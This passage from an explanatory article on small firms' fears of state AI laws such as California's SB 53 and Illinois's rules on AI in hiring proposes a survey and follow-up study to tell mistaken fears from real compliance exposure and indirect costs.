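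A small employer's fear of state AI laws can be partly justified even if its fear of SB 53 is not. Some worries about Illinois's hiring notices are reasonable, so supporters of frontier AI bills are wrong to dismiss all such fears as industry propaganda. But those worries are not a reason to spare laboratories from safety rules, as business groups claim.

### A survey that would separate the fears

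To find out how many owners are mistaken, researchers would need to know each firm's true exposure as well as its owner's beliefs. They could draw firms at random from business records instead of an online panel, and start by asking whether each firm uses no AI, buys finished tools, builds on another company's model, fine-tunes an open one or trains its own. They would also ask where the firm has employees, whether it uses AI in hiring, and how much it has spent on its largest training run.

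They could then name particular laws and ask whether each one applies to the firm, with "don't know" as an option. Three firms with twelve employees each would have different correct answers.

| Firm | Does SB 53 put duties on it? | Does Illinois's law on AI in hiring cover it? | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago café that uses AI to sort job applications | No | Yes | Overlooking the Illinois law |
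| San Francisco startup that sells an app built on a purchased model, with no staff in Illinois | No | No | Thinking that SB 53 requires safety reports from it |
| San Francisco startup that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, with no staff in Illinois | Yes, the lighter ones while its revenue is small | No | Assuming that small companies are exempt from SB 53 |

A random sample of small firms would include many cafés but almost no startups that train frontier models. If one small firm in 10,000 trained such models, a survey of 4,000 would probably include none. Researchers would have to recruit these startups separately, perhaps from lists of companies that have raised large sums from investors, and report their answers separately.

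Owners who said they were worried would then choose their reasons from a list that included their own paperwork, suppliers' prices, the loss of open models and possible future rules. Researchers should count a café owner's fear of having to file safety reports under SB 53 as an error, but not a prediction that suppliers will raise prices.

The survey could also test whether the Chamber's wording affects how many firms say they are worried. Researchers would randomly assign each firm to judge either the original statement about privacy, AI and technology laws or one that mentioned only laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans. With about 800 firms in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points in the share of worried firms.

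Surveys of beliefs cannot show whether the indirect costs are real, but researchers could test this by following the same firms for two or three years and collecting their AI invoices and contracts. They would note each price rise or new term that a supplier attributed to a state law. Suppliers might blame a law for increases they had planned anyway, so the researchers should also compare price changes at developers covered by SB 53 with price changes at developers it does not cover.
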